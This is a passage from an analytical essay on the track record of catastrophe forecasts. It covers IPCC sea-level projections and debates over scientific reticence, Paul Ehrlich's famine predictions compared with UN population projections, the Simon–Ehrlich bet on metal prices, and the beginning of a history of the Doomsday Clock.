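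Brysse and colleagues think the attacks made NASA more cautious, and they quote a spokesman who said there would be no further press release "until we have a complete story to tell." But the dates don't fit well. The spokesman said this before NASA withdrew the warning on 30 April, and the two newspaper attacks they quote appeared in May. According to NASA's own history, he was explaining why the agency would not publish an interim report. Some of the team wanted one because they had newer findings, which were milder. In this case, the delay left an alarming forecast uncorrected for weeks.

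The 1992 forecast also erred toward alarm, so it isn't an example of erring on the side of least drama. It does show what can happen to scientists who over-predict, which may well have frightened other scientists.

### The West Antarctic ice sheet in the 2007 report

If the West Antarctic ice sheet disintegrated, sea level would rise by 3 to 6 metres over a period of centuries to millennia. The authors of the IPCC's 2001 report judged it stable until at least 2100. While their successors were preparing the 2007 report, new observations showed parts of the ice sheet changing much faster than in the models, which scientists had always distrusted for periods shorter than tens of thousands of years. According to Brysse and colleagues, the 2007 authors had at least four ways to deal with this:

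- They could use the existing ice-sheet models and explain the newly discovered limitations.
- They could estimate the ice sheet's contribution by several simpler methods and publish all the results, with comments on how far to trust each.
- They could leave out future changes in ice flow and present their total as a probable lower bound.
- They could add up what they knew how to calculate (the expansion of warming seawater, mountain glaciers, melting on the surface of the ice sheets), assume that ice would keep flowing into the sea at about the recent rate, and make no forecast of changes in that flow.

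The IPCC's 2007 assessment projected a sea-level rise of 0.18 to 0.59 metres by 2100, with a note that the range excluded "future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow." Many readers missed the note. Hansen (2007), in *Scientific reticence and sea level rise*, complained that the media were reporting a reduced forecast. Soon afterwards, individual scientists published estimates as high as 2 metres.

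Brysse and colleagues call this the least alarming of the available choices, but that seems only partly right. The third option would have used the same numbers under a more worrying label. The first might have given lower numbers, because the existing models had missed the ice loss that started the argument. Brysse and colleagues also concede that nobody can yet measure the error in a projection for 2100. *Scientists Have Been Underestimating the Pace of Climate Change*, a later Scientific American article by members of the same research group, calls the estimates "almost certainly too low," but that judgement rests on newer science, not on tide gauges.

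Several IPCC authors told O'Reilly that the decision was the best they could have made with the information they had. Richard Alley, one of the lead authors, said in 2007 that many people had wanted the IPCC to extrapolate, "but we dug our heels in." Judith Curry, a climatologist who often criticises the IPCC, found no misconduct either. In *On the rapid disintegration of projections* (2012), she blames overconfidence in the 2001 report and the later authors' failure to explain why they had become less certain. She would have published the full range of plausible estimates, including back-of-the-envelope ones.

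### What could make a group understate a danger

Brysse and colleagues explain climate scientists' caution mainly by norms of restraint, and their best evidence comes from outside climate science. In the 1980s many palaeontologists resisted the idea that a meteorite had killed the dinosaurs, although no industry or political party had a stake in the answer. Dale Russell, a palaeontologist in the debate, wrote that a typical colleague, when offered a catastrophic explanation, would favour whichever hypothesis fitted the data and satisfied "the principle of minimum astonishment." The episode shows that scientists can prefer undramatic explanations without outside pressure, but it can't show that they understate dangers, because the debate was about a past event that threatened nobody.

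Hansen adds anecdotes about reticence in climate science. At a meeting in 1989, colleagues told a reporter it bothered them that a scientist was telling Congress "things that we are reluctant to say ourselves." Years later, a lawyer for car manufacturers challenged Hansen to name one glaciologist who publicly agreed that the sea would probably rise by more than a metre this century if emissions kept growing. He couldn't, although he had sensed deep concern in private conversations. In *Dangerous Reticence* (2016), he recalls withdrawing a paper from a leading journal after an anonymous member of its editorial board objected to the word "dangerous" as a value judgement. Hansen admits he could not see how to prove that reticence existed.

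The science writer Philip Ball (2007), in *When it's right to be reticent*, defends the caution of Hansen's colleagues in 1989. Ball writes that Hansen was almost certainly right that people were warming the planet, but that the evidence was not yet in and "he could just as easily have been wrong." Waiting for evidence is a bias only if scientists require less of it for reassuring statements than for alarming ones, and Hansen's stories don't show that they do.

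Two scientists have spoken directly about fear of attack. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, told Brysse that assessments follow a "crying wolf principle," and that scientists' best guesses for many climate scenarios "were actually worse than those in the report." Neil Harris, an ozone chemist who contributed to two IPCC reports, said that industry had "absolutely vilified" Ben Santer, the lead author of a 1995 chapter that attributed warming to human activity, and that others had become more careful as a result. Brysse and colleagues list both men's remarks as coming from a group interview in Cambridge on the same day, so the two accounts are probably not independent.

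Funding could encourage either caution or alarm. Hansen believes that scientists who preached caution did better at winning grants, and reports that the US Department of Energy reversed a decision to fund his group after he published a 1981 paper on the effects of burning fossil fuels. Shapiro, who like Hansen was a party to the dispute he described, alleged in 1992 that researchers were using doomsday scenarios to get money.

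Brysse and colleagues doubt that political attacks are the main cause, since the pressure was heaviest in the United States and IPCC authors come from all over the world. They also knew of no comparable pressure from environmentalists who wanted more drama. Such pressure has since appeared in Linden's 2019 newspaper article, and Spratt (2025) raised the question again in *Is scientific reticence hindering climate understanding?*

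The search for consensus can produce underestimates even if nobody is timid. In the Scientific American article's example, most experts put some quantity between 1 and 10, but a few think it could be as high as 100. Everyone accepts the lower range, so a group that publishes only what all its members agree on will publish 1 to 10. Or suppose, with invented figures, that eight experts guess 5 and two guess 50. Their average is 14, but the group will probably settle near 5. This procedure leans toward caution only when the dissenters expect more danger than the majority, as they did for the ice sheet. If the two dissenters had guessed close to zero, settling on 5 would have overstated the danger.

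The researchers have given different accounts of how much the pressure to agree mattered in 2007. In the Scientific American article, they write that the impulse to speak with one voice "arose strongly" in the ice-sheet debate. But *The rapid disintegration of projections* (O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer, 2012) reports, in a passage that Curry reprints, that interviewees never mentioned pressure to reach a consensus. The IPCC authors also wrote openly that there was "no consensus" about the ice, which would be odd if they had felt they had to agree.

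A plainer explanation is that the authors left out what they could not model. They stated the omission next to the numbers, so we don't need interviews to confirm it. But they did not have to leave it out. O'Reilly and colleagues point out that another IPCC working group, assessing long-term ice loss for the same round of reports, gave a range of outcomes and stated its confidence in them. Both groups presumably shared the same scientific norms and faced the same critics, so the difference probably lay in how each treated a quantity it had no trusted model for.

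Omission also fits the measurements best. The large underestimates were in sea level and ice, not temperature, and models lacked important sea-level and ice processes or simulated them badly. If norms or fear were the main cause, the temperature projections should have been too low as well, since global temperature was at the centre of the public argument. Norms may still affect what scientists do about a gap in their models. The 2007 assessment left its gap open rather than fill it with a rough estimate. A rough but reassuring estimate might have met less resistance, but nobody has tested this.

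### Few cases and no control group

The study by Brysse and colleagues rests on two main cases, which the team chose after the controversies about them. One was an over-prediction, and the other concerns 2100. The study had no control group, such as a set of assessments in which an alarming conclusion carried no penalty. Michael Oppenheimer, one of the four researchers, had criticised the 2007 decision in print before the team studied it.

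Brysse and colleagues partly acknowledge this, describing the projections they reviewed as a small share of all those in climate science. They also accept that if the climate responds nonlinearly, projections could lag behind it even if the people who made them were unbiased. In the Scientific American article, the group adds that it saw the same underestimation in assessments of acid rain and the ozone hole, but that each case would need close examination to tell whether these causes were at work. The extra cases help, although the same researchers selected and interpreted them.

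What counts as an underestimate is also open to dispute. Summer Praetorius, a geologist whose comments Science Feedback published, objected that Linden had treated recent heatwaves and hurricanes as things scientists "failed to predict." Scientists cannot forecast particular events decades ahead, and they offered long-term projections instead.

Later researchers tried to test the idea by counting the ratings that IPCC authors give their findings. These ratings use fixed scales, from very low to very high confidence and from exceptionally unlikely to virtually certain. *Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments* (Herrando-Pérez, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2019) counts 3,191 of them in the IPCC's 2013 report on physical science. Average confidence was medium, and the most certain category on each scale never made up more than 8% of the ratings. The paper calls the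 tone "remarkably conservative," given how firmly scientists agree that people are changing the climate.

A rating of "medium confidence" is conservative only if the evidence justified a higher one, and counting how often the phrase appears can't show that. A long report on unsettled questions should contain many such ratings. The IPCC did express very high confidence in its headline finding that people influence the climate, the point on which scientists agree most. Hedged wording doesn't show a lean toward mild outcomes either, because authors hedge reassuring findings too. A more informative test would be to collect everything the IPCC once called "likely," meaning a chance of at least 66%, and see how much of it came true. If nearly all of it did, the IPCC was too cautious.

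Coverage of extreme warming is a more direct test. *Climate endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites text-mining studies which found that IPCC reports cover warming of 3 °C or more too little for its likelihood, and that coverage has shifted over time toward 2 °C and below. Erring on the side of least drama would produce roughly this pattern, but whether the coverage is too low depends on how likely 3 °C is. Pielke, in *Are we focusing too little on a climate apocalypse?*, objects that Kemp's team expected up to 3.9 °C by 2100 based on emissions data that ended in 2015, while a newer analysis put the upper end at 2.9 °C. He thinks researchers, if anything, focus too much on extreme scenarios, and their habit of using the highest emissions scenario as a default supports him. Governments also agreed in 2015 on goals of 1.5 and 2 °C, which would have drawn attention to those levels even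 if scientists had no tendency toward caution.

### Dated predictions of catastrophe

Scientists have far less room for caveats in the press than in an IPCC chapter. The climatologist Stephen Schneider called the resulting problem a "double ethical bind." Scientists have promised to tell the whole truth, doubts included, but as human beings they also want to prevent a disaster. That requires public support and therefore media coverage, so, he wrote, they have to "offer up scary scenarios, make simplified, dramatic statements" and say little about their doubts. Critics often quote that part as a confession and leave out the end, where Schneider writes that each scientist must find a balance between being effective and being honest, and adds, "I hope that means being both." The full passage still describes a pressure on scientists to sound alarming.

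In *Apocalypse now?* (2021), Rode and Fischbeck collected 79 predictions of climate catastrophe, the kind of forecast in which that pull should be strongest. The predictions go back to the first Earth Day in 1970. By the end of 2020, 48 of them had passed their dates and all 48 had failed, according to a summary from the researchers' university, *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021). About 43% of the 79 did not mention uncertainty.

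Scientists mentioned uncertainty in 81% of their predictions, and other people did so in less than half of theirs. These figures put a lower limit on the scientists' share of the sample. If that share is *s*, and other people mentioned uncertainty in at most half of their predictions, then to reach the overall rate of 57%

0.81*s* + 0.5(1 − *s*) ≥ 0.57, so *s* ≥ 0.07 / 0.31 ≈ 0.23.

Scientists therefore made nearly a quarter of the predictions, and possibly more. They evidently do predict dates for catastrophes, but being a scientist makes someone more likely to add a caveat.

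Audiences were less likely to see that caveat, since predictions that didn't mention uncertainty appeared in more search results. Rode and Fischbeck conclude that media coverage may be "anti-uncertainty" rather than "anti-science." Fame could explain some of the difference. Prince Charles, whom they describe as a serial failed forecaster along with Paul Ehrlich, would appear in many search results however carefully he phrased a warning. Still, someone who learned about climate change mainly from such headlines would see forecasts that lean toward alarm, even in years when official sea-level reports leaned toward caution.

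Rode and Fischbeck looked only for predictions of apocalypse, so their sample leaves out reassurances that proved wrong. Those 48 failures can show that dated predictions of catastrophe have a terrible record, but not that individual climate forecasters exaggerate on average.

The 48 predictions that had expired by the end of 2020 are also not typical of the 79. Only 11 of the 79 date from before 2000, so at least 37 of the expired predictions were made later and set a date no more than 20 years ahead. The other 31 predictions had not yet had a chance to fail. On average, forecasters put the catastrophe 22 years ahead before 2000 and 21 years ahead afterwards, which the researchers take to mean that it is always about 20 years away. Prince Charles did keep postponing the date, but the steady average doesn't prove that anyone else did, because different people made the earlier and later predictions.

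Some warnings of this kind also set deadlines. Prince Charles spoke of "irretrievable ecosystem collapse" if people did not act by a certain time, but the world could pass a point of no return without anyone noticing at the time. Campaigners turned a paragraph from an assessment, the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5 °C of warming, into a claim that only 12 years remained to prevent dangerous climate change.

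One scientist can write in both ways. In 2007 Hansen was a co-author of the comparison by Rahmstorf and colleagues, which warned readers not to make too much of a short period. The same year, writing alone, he offered a calculation in which ice sheets add 1 cm to sea level between 2005 and 2015 and the amount doubles every decade. By 2095 the total is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 256 = 511 cm,

or about 5 metres, half of it in the last decade. Hansen wrote that he could not prove the ten-year doubling time but was confident that it gave a far better estimate than a straight line. The first 20 years contribute only 3 cm, less than 1% of the total, so early measurements can test the doubling but will reveal little about the 5 metres.

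Hansen thought reticence was fine for the IPCC, but he wanted a separate panel of leading scientists to report in plain language. Ball replied that this amounted to asking the scientific community to speak unscientifically. He thought the community should stay cautious in public, while individuals should feel free to voice intuitions that go beyond the evidence. If scientists follow that advice, their personal forecasts will be bolder than their joint reports, even if everyone is honest.

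The glaciologist John Mercer took such a risk in 1978 when he suggested that global warming could destroy the West Antarctic ice sheet and, in Ball's summary, raise the sea by more than 5 metres within 50 years. Hansen recalls that scientists who called Mercer alarmist seemed more authoritative. The 50 years end in 2028, and the sea has so far risen by well under half a metre. Mercer saw earlier than most that the ice was vulnerable, but if his warning counts as a forecast, it was wrong by metres. The IPCC's 1996 report understated the ice sheets' contribution to sea-level rise by centimetres.

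## Famine forecasts, official projections and the Simon–Ehrlich bet

The 50-year period of Mercer's forecast is not quite over, but the deadlines of the best-known famine forecasts of the 1960s passed decades ago. While campaigners were predicting mass starvation, United Nations demographers were projecting future population, so we can compare a public alarm with official projections.

The most famous alarm came from Paul Ehrlich, then known mainly for his research on butterflies. *The Population Bomb* (Ehrlich, 1968) begins, "The battle to feed all of humanity is over." According to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation*, he and his wife Anne wrote the first draft in about three weeks from his lecture notes. Her name stayed off the cover because the publisher thought a single author would get more attention. The book sold more than two million copies.

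### What the Ehrlichs and the Paddocks predicted

Ehrlich stated his main predictions flatly. He wrote that "hundreds of millions of people are going to starve to death" in the 1970s, that no crash program could stop it, and that "nothing can prevent a substantial increase in the world death rate." In a later chapter he admitted that he could only guess at the scale of the famines, but he had no doubt that they would happen. He used an estimate that at least 3.5 million people were already starving to death each year, and called this "a mere handful" compared with the numbers who would be starving in a decade or so.

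Ehrlich's most specific claims were about India. He dismissed as a fantasy an Indian diplomat's hope that the country would be self-sufficient in food by 1971. He wrote that he had yet to meet anyone familiar with the situation who expected this by then, "if ever." He quoted Raymond Ewell, a self-described old India hand, who did not see how the country could feed 200 million more people by 1980, although it might by 1990 or 2000. He also quoted the agricultural economist Louis Bean, who thought India's grain harvest had reached its maximum at 93 to 95 million tons. Bean put the odds at two to one that it would stay between 88 and 96 million tons for the next two or three years.

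The book also contains three stories about the following 15 years, which Ehrlich called "just possibilities, not predictions." In one, hunger in Asia contributes to a war with China, and nuclear fallout kills more than 100 million Americans. Another ends with a general nuclear war that leaves cockroaches as the most intelligent survivors. In the third, which he offered as the cheerful one, the United States stops sending food to India and Egypt, perhaps half a billion people starve, and the worst is over by 1985. It would be unfair to score the wars as failed forecasts, since Ehrlich presented the plots as hypothetical. But he treated the famines as certain, insisting that disasters like these "will occur as mankind slips into the famine decades," and he challenged readers to invent a more optimistic story.

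A year earlier, the brothers William and Paul Paddock, an agronomist and a retired diplomat, had published *Famine 1975!* They predicted that from 1975 the United States would no longer have enough spare food for every country that needed it, and would have to choose which to help, as army doctors choose among the wounded. According to *Threat of Famine*, an October 1968 review by the World Socialist Movement, they would have abandoned India, Egypt and Haiti as hopeless and left Libya and Gambia to manage without aid, but thought American food could save Pakistan and Tunisia.

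Ehrlich went further in articles and interviews than in the book. In 1970, he said the end would come within 15 years and forecast that 100 to 200 million people a year would starve to death during the coming decade. The science writer Matt Ridley quotes the starvation forecast in the Genetic Literacy Project's *The battle to feed humanity is over*, which appeared after Ehrlich died in March 2026.

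Some other quotations are less fair to Ehrlich. Vox's *The man who bet against humanity — and lost* (2026) reports that he predicted 65 million American famine deaths between 1980 and 1989. That number appears to come from a 1970 magazine piece he wrote as an imaginary look back from the year 2000, so it belongs with the scenarios. Vox also reports him as saying that India could never feed 200 million more people. In the book, this was Ewell's opinion, and the claim was only that India could not do so by 1980.

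### Famine deaths, death rates and harvests

Famines killed four to five million people in the 1970s, according to a count by the economist Stephen Devereux that Smithsonian Magazine calls widely accepted, and most of those deaths were due to war. Ehrlich's forecast of "hundreds of millions" of deaths meant at least 200 million, so it was at least 40 times too high. It also exceeded the number of famine deaths in the previous hundred years. The World Peace Foundation's *Historical Trends in Famine Mortality*, which covers famines that killed at least 100,000 people, puts the total at about 130 million from 1870 to 1970 and under nine million from 1970 to 2022.

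These counts are rough. Researchers did remarkably few studies of famine deaths between the 1960s and the 1990s, especially in Africa, according to the World Peace Foundation's *Famine Datasets Methodological Annex* (2025). But even if the counts for the 1970s missed nine out of ten deaths, the true toll would be about 50 million, a quarter of the lowest number consistent with Ehrlich's forecast.

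Ridley makes the decline in famine deaths look steeper by starting from the 1960s, when famines killed 29.7 million people, compared with 1.1 million in the 2010s. Most of the 1960s deaths came from China's Great Leap Forward famine, which was over by 1962, six years before Ehrlich's book. A fairer baseline is the average decade between 1870 and 1970, which had about 13 million famine deaths. The 1970s had roughly a third of that number.

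We can also work out what Ehrlich's forecast implied for the world death rate. If 200 million extra people had died over ten years, in a population of about four billion, the rate would have risen by

20 million a year ÷ 4 billion = 5 deaths per 1,000 people.

The world death rate was about 13 per 1,000 when Paul Ehrlich wrote *The Population Bomb*, and his forecast implied that it would rise to about 18. Instead it fell from 13 in 1965–74 to 10 in 1985–90, according to Wikipedia's article on the book.

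India's grain harvest passed Bean's supposed maximum within two years. Official Indian figures put it at about 94 million tonnes in 1968–69, 99.5 million in 1969–70 and 108 million in 1970–71. Bean's odds left a one-in-three chance that the harvest would fall outside his range, so missing the range was consistent with his forecast, but he was wrong to call the top of it a maximum. By 1974 India was self-sufficient in grain, according to the economics website Econlib, although a drought had caused about 100,000 deaths there in 1972–73. Self-sufficiency came three years later than the diplomat whom Ehrlich mocked had predicted, and seven years after the Paddocks had dismissed the country as hopeless.

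Ehrlich expected food production in poor countries to keep falling further behind population. World population has more than doubled since then, and calorie consumption per person has risen 24%, so total consumption is at least 2 × 1.24 ≈ 2.5 times what it was. According to UN figures cited in Smithsonian Magazine, about one person in four was hungry in 1968 and about one in ten half a century later.

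### How well people predicted the population

Ehrlich was nearly right about the number of people. He gave the world's population a doubling time of about 37 years, and elsewhere in the book he equated 500 million people with one person in seven, which implies a total of 3.5 billion. Growth at that pace gives

3.5 × 2^(12/37) ≈ 4.4 billion people in 1980,

and the actual figure was 4.44 billion. The same calculation for 2000 gives about 6.4 billion, roughly 5% too many. Ehrlich did not offer this as a forecast, and he called endless doubling an absurd assumption, but his demographic starting point was sound.

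The UN's official projections were about as good. The National Research Council's *Beyond Six Billion* (2000) checked the projections for 2000. Our World in Data's *The UN has made population projections for more than 50 years* (2023) gives the comparison for 1980, and Population Matters' *Reproductive Rights and Global Population Projections* gives it for 1990.

| Year of UN projection | Year projected | Projected population | Actual population | Error |
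|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 2000 | 6.28 billion | 6.06 billion | +3.6% |
| 1968 | 1980 | 4.46 billion | 4.44 billion | +0.5% |
| 1968 | 1990 | 5.44 billion | 5.38 billion | +1.1% |
| 1968 | 2000 | About 6.5 billion | 6.06 billion | +7% |

The 1968 projection of world population in 2000 was the least accurate that the National Research Council examined, and all the others came within 4% of the actual figure. In a later paper on projection errors, Bulatao notes that 11 world forecasts made since 1957 missed by an average of 2.6%.

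Every UN projection of world population in 2000 was too high, but only slightly. Demographers underestimated how fast fertility would fall in several countries, but they also underestimated how long people would live in most regions, which partly offset the first error. Projections for single countries were much less accurate. For those made in 1972, the average absolute error in a country's population in 2000 was 18% and the average signed error was 8%. The accurate world totals therefore make demographers look better informed about particular countries than they were.

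Demographers also had an easier job than anyone trying to forecast famine. Most people alive in a given year will still be alive 30 or 40 years later, so much of the population of 1980 could already be counted in 1968. Famine deaths are harder to predict because they can go from almost none to millions in a year and back again.

The UN's 1968 population projection for 1980 was too high by only about 20 million people, so slower growth cannot explain why the famines Ehrlich predicted for the 1970s did not occur. He was wrong about the effects of population growth.

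### Why more people did not mean more famine

Ehrlich thought that population would outgrow the harvest and that the resulting shortages would kill people on an enormous scale. Population did not outgrow the harvest, mainly because crops improved. The plant scientist Norman Borlaug had spent years in Mexico breeding wheat that yielded far more grain, and farmers in India were starting to grow it by the time the Ehrlichs were writing.

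Both the Ehrlichs and the Paddocks knew about the new crops. The Paddocks thought Borlaug's work would not be enough to save India. Ehrlich called the new wheat and rice varieties "hopeful signs" but said it was too early to judge their potential. He was quicker to draw conclusions from bad news. When food production per person fell by 2% in 1966 after poor harvests, he treated the fall as part of a trend, but when early figures for 1967 showed a recovery of 5 or 6%, he put it down largely to good weather. Ehrlich mocked optimists by comparing them to people who take a slightly milder night in late December for a sign of spring, but two bad harvests are equally poor evidence of a long-term decline.

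Falling fertility matters more for the decades after 1980. Ehrlich expected "the greatest baby boom of all time" as the many children in poor countries grew up, and he wrote that family planning could not stop population growth because parents there wanted large families. He knew that birth rates had fallen in rich countries once children became expensive to raise, but he did not foresee how soon much of the poorer world would follow. He also blamed modern medicine for population growth, since it kept more people alive. Ridley points out that medicine also helped slow that growth, because parents who expect their children to survive choose to have fewer.

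The link between food shortages and famine deaths was also weaker than Ehrlich assumed. Our World in Data's *Famines* (2013) compares two famines in northern China that began in similar weather. The one in the 1870s killed 9 to 13 million people, and the one in the 1920s killed about half a million, partly because relief could travel on newly built transport links. When drought struck the Indian state of Bihar in 1966–67, just before Ehrlich's book came out, the United States sent India a quarter of its own wheat crop. Officials recorded very few extra deaths, although later researchers have distrusted their figures.

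A famine can also happen without a shortage. During the 1974 famine in Bangladesh, food per person did not drop significantly. People expected floods to ruin the harvest, so they bought and hoarded rice, the price soared, and the poor could not afford to eat. Wars or dictatorships caused most of the worst famines of the twentieth century, so politics would have been more useful than birth rates for predicting them.

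Ehrlich's extrapolation allowed for little adaptation. He assumed that farmers would keep doing roughly what they had been doing and that food aid would run out. A famine projection has to account for adaptation even over a decade or two, a period in which a population projection can omit most of it without going far wrong.

### The Ehrlichs' defence

*The Population Bomb Revisited*, which Paul and Anne Ehrlich published in 2009, called the scenarios in *The Population Bomb* their biggest tactical error, but also said the original book had been too optimistic. Paul Ehrlich later told Smithsonian Magazine that he would leave the scenarios out if he could write the book again, because people kept quoting them as predictions. That is a fair answer to critics who hold the scenarios' nuclear wars against him, but it doesn't cover the prologue, where he predicted hundreds of millions of deaths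 without calling it a scenario.

Ehrlich also suggested in 2009 that 200 to 300 million people had died of hunger since 1968. That total is similar to the one he had forecast for a single decade, but over 41 years it averages about five to seven million deaths a year. The book gives two estimates for the late 1960s: 3.5 million starvation deaths a year worldwide, and five million deaths a year from malnutrition among Indian children alone. By his own figures, then, people kept dying of hunger at roughly the rate he had once called a mere handful, even though the world's population had nearly doubled by 2009.

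A stronger defence would be that the warning worked. Ehrlich thought the book had helped mostly by getting people to accept population control as something they could debate. If people then acted in time to prevent the famines, his was a self-defeating forecast. The dates are against this:

- No major newspaper reviewed the book for four months after it came out in May 1968, and Ehrlich became famous only in February 1970, when he appeared on Johnny Carson's television show.
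- Borlaug won the Nobel Peace Prize that same year, for work he had begun in the 1940s.
- India could feed itself by 1974. Its government's mass sterilisation campaign, which recorded more than eight million operations in a single year, came after that.

Birth control could not have done much for the food supply that quickly. India was adding 14 to 18 million people a year. Even if Ehrlich's television appearances had cut this growth by a fifth from 1971, India would have had about 12 million fewer people by 1975, all of them small children, out of more than 550 million. Ehrlich had also ruled out in advance the defence that his warnings prevented the famines, as Morgenthau did for nuclear war, by writing that the famines would come whatever programs people began.

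The argument is stronger if it gives the credit to earlier alarms. Foundations and governments paid for crop research partly because they feared hunger, and the bad harvests of 1965 and 1966 probably made Indian officials keener to try the new wheat. But all this was already under way when the Ehrlichs and the Paddocks were writing. They knew about the new crops, and forecasters have to allow for precautions that people are already taking.

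Some of the forecasters' recommendations could have made the famines they predicted more likely. If the United States had followed the Paddocks' advice and stopped food aid to India, more Indians would probably have starved in the next drought, and the forecast would have looked more accurate.

The wider population scare also showed that an error toward alarm can do harm even when the feared event never happens. In the Philippines, birth-control pills were thrown from helicopters over remote villages. Many Indian states made sterilisation a condition for getting water, electricity or ration cards, and health workers in several other countries earned more for each contraceptive device they inserted. Ehrlich was one of many people raising the alarm, and Smithsonian Magazine notes that he did not advocate the programs' brutality. But he wanted the United States to press other governments to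 run vasectomy campaigns, and Ridley quotes him defending "coercion in a good cause."

The *New York Times* obituary of Ehrlich called his forecasts premature, and Ridley replied that they were "radically, completely, spectacularly wrong." A premature forecast eventually comes true, but Ehrlich's forecast for the 1970s still has not, more than 46 years after the decade ended. Ehrlich regarded the fall in hunger as a temporary reprieve. Famines did kill over a million people between 2020 and 2023, according to Human Progress' *Famines kill far fewer people today than they did in the past*, so the decline can stall. Nobody can rule out a much larger reversal, but leaving the date out of later warnings does not make the original forecast correct.

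A historian writing in The Conversation in 2018 was kinder to Ehrlich, crediting him with getting much right, including the strain that more people put on the environment, "even if many details and his timing were off." Ehrlich deserves some credit for that, but the predicted timing made his book frightening, and he used it to argue that there was no time for gentler policies.

### The bet with Julian Simon

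Julian Simon, an economist at the University of Maryland, thought that when a shortage makes a material expensive, people use less of it, look for more, recycle it and invent substitutes, and that it eventually costs less than it did before the shortage. He offered to let Ehrlich choose any raw materials and any date more than a year away, and to bet that their inflation-adjusted price would fall by then.

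Ehrlich accepted, along with the scientists John Holdren and John Harte. They picked copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and signed the contract in the autumn of 1980. The two sides set up a notional $1,000 basket, with $200 of each metal, and agreed to price the same quantities again ten years later. If the basket had risen to $1,500 in 1980 dollars, Simon would have owed $500. Ehrlich's side could lose at most $1,000, while Simon's possible loss had no limit.

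All five metals became cheaper, and in October 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07. The basket was therefore worth

$1,000 − $576.07 = $423.93

in 1980 money, a fall of about 58%. Human Progress' *Luck or insight*, a 2020 article by Gale Pooley and Marian Tupy, gives the real fall as 36%, but that would have meant a cheque for about $360. US consumer prices rose by nearly 60% over the decade, so the basket must have cost about $670 in the dollars of 1990. Their figure is closer to the fall before adjusting for inflation.

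Ehrlich would have won the bet in most ten-year periods since 1900, according to *Luck or skill* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2010), which compared the inflation-adjusted price of the same basket at the start and end of each period up to 2008. The decade that he and Simon happened to choose was one of the 15 worst for him. *Better lucky than good* (Emmett and Grabowski, 2022) treated the bet as a financial contract and simulated many possible price histories. Ehrlich won in 63% of them, according to the blog post *More evidence that Julian Simon was lucky in the Simon-Ehrlich bet* (2022).

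Pooley and Tupy got the opposite result by measuring prices in the hours an American blue-collar worker would have to work to buy the basket. They then left out years when the United States was at war, because the contract would have been void if the country had been at war on the closing date in 1990.

| Study | How the price was measured | Periods | Share won by Ehrlich |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiel and colleagues | Adjusted for inflation, over 10 years | 99 | 61.6% |
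| Kiel and colleagues | Adjusted for inflation, over 25 years | 84 | 59.5% |
| Emmett and Grabowski | Simulated prices | – | 63% |
| Pooley and Tupy | Hours of work, over 10 years | 110 | 45.8% |
| Pooley and Tupy | Hours of work, without war years | 73 | 30.1% |

Hours of work are a reasonable measure of what people can afford, which was what Simon cared about most. But wages rise when the whole economy becomes more productive, so a metal can take fewer hours of work to buy even as its price rises relative to other goods. The contract was about inflation-adjusted prices, so Kiel's team ran the fairer test. Pooley and Tupy also count the War on Terror as a war, which excludes years of the 2000s metals boom, when Ehrlich would have done best.

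These percentages are less reliable than they look because the periods overlap. The decade from 1980 to 1990 shares nine of its ten years with the decade from 1981 to 1991. The record since 1900 contains only about ten separate decades, and ten tosses of a fair coin give at least six heads 38% of the time. In an earlier study that used separate decades, Simon won five of the ten in the twentieth century. On inflation-adjusted prices, the bet seems to have been roughly even, perhaps slightly favoring Ehrlich.

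A single bet provides some evidence, but not much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the basket's price had a 70% chance of rising if Ehrlich's view was right and a 40% chance if Simon's was. The chance of a fall was then 30% under Ehrlich's view and 60% under Simon's, so someone who had thought the two views equally likely should have come to think Simon's twice as likely as Ehrlich's. The missing famines justify a much larger shift. The bet also had nothing to do with food, and the famine forecast had already failed by 1980, so Simon's win added little to the case against that forecast.

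Another environmental bet ended in the same year with the opposite result. According to the environmental writer Donella Meadows, the climate scientist James Hansen won $100 from a sceptic named Ellsaesser after 1990 was the hottest year on record. Ellsaesser said "I think he lucked out" and did not change his mind about the climate. In 1990, people could therefore cite a famous bet to argue either that environmental pessimists are usually right or that they are usually wrong.

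Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider later offered Simon a second bet, on measures such as global temperature and the amount of farmland and firewood per person. Simon declined. According to a reader's comment on Econlib, he was willing to bet only on measures of how well people lived, such as life expectancy. *Truth Serum*, a blog post about the second bet, quotes researchers who award Ehrlich and Schneider the wager on cropland per person without needing much data, because the population grew substantially between 1994 and 2004 and each person's share of the land was bound to shrink.

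## The Doomsday Clock as a signal of urgency

The Doomsday Clock is a picture of a clock face on which midnight stands for a global catastrophe caused by human technology. The people who set it move the minute hand to show how close they think that catastrophe is. They have never committed to anything as definite as the bet between Simon and Ehrlich. Simon could collect his winnings because the two had agreed in writing on five metals and a date.

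The Doomsday Clock belongs to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine and non-profit organisation founded in 1945 by scientists from the American atomic bomb project. It first appeared on the magazine's cover in June 1947. The artist Martyl Langsdorf set it at seven minutes to midnight because "it suited my eye," according to the Bulletin's *The Doomsday Clock Through Time*, so every later setting is an adjustment to a number chosen for its looks.

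For the Clock's first 26 years, Eugene Rabinowitch, the Bulletin's editor, decided when to move its hand. He talked to scientists and other experts in many countries and explained each change in print. After he died in 1973, the board of directors took over. A vote in 2008 split that board in two, and one half, the *Science and Security Board*, now sets the Clock, according to the Bulletin's page about it. Its members are specialists in nuclear weapons, climate and new technologies. They consult a group of sponsors that includes eight Nobel laureates and announce the time each January.

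The board doesn't use a formula to set the clock. Rachel Bronson, then the Bulletin's president, said in The Walrus' *The Doomsday Clock* that the time is "a judgment based on whether humanity is safer or at greater risk" than in earlier years. The Bulletin has moved the hand 27 times, 19 toward midnight and eight away from it. These are the main settings, with the reasons the Bulletin gave.

| Year | Time to midnight | Main reason |
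|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 7 minutes | Starting position |
| 1949 | 3 minutes | First Soviet atomic bomb test |
| 1953 | 2 minutes | American and Soviet hydrogen bomb tests |
| 1960 | 7 minutes | Superpowers avoided direct confrontation; scientists cooperated |
| 1963 | 12 minutes | Treaty ending nuclear tests in the atmosphere |
| 1984 | 3 minutes | US–Soviet dialogue virtually stopped |
| 1991 | 17 minutes | End of the Cold War; treaty cutting long-range weapons |
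| 1998 | 9 minutes | Indian and Pakistani nuclear tests |
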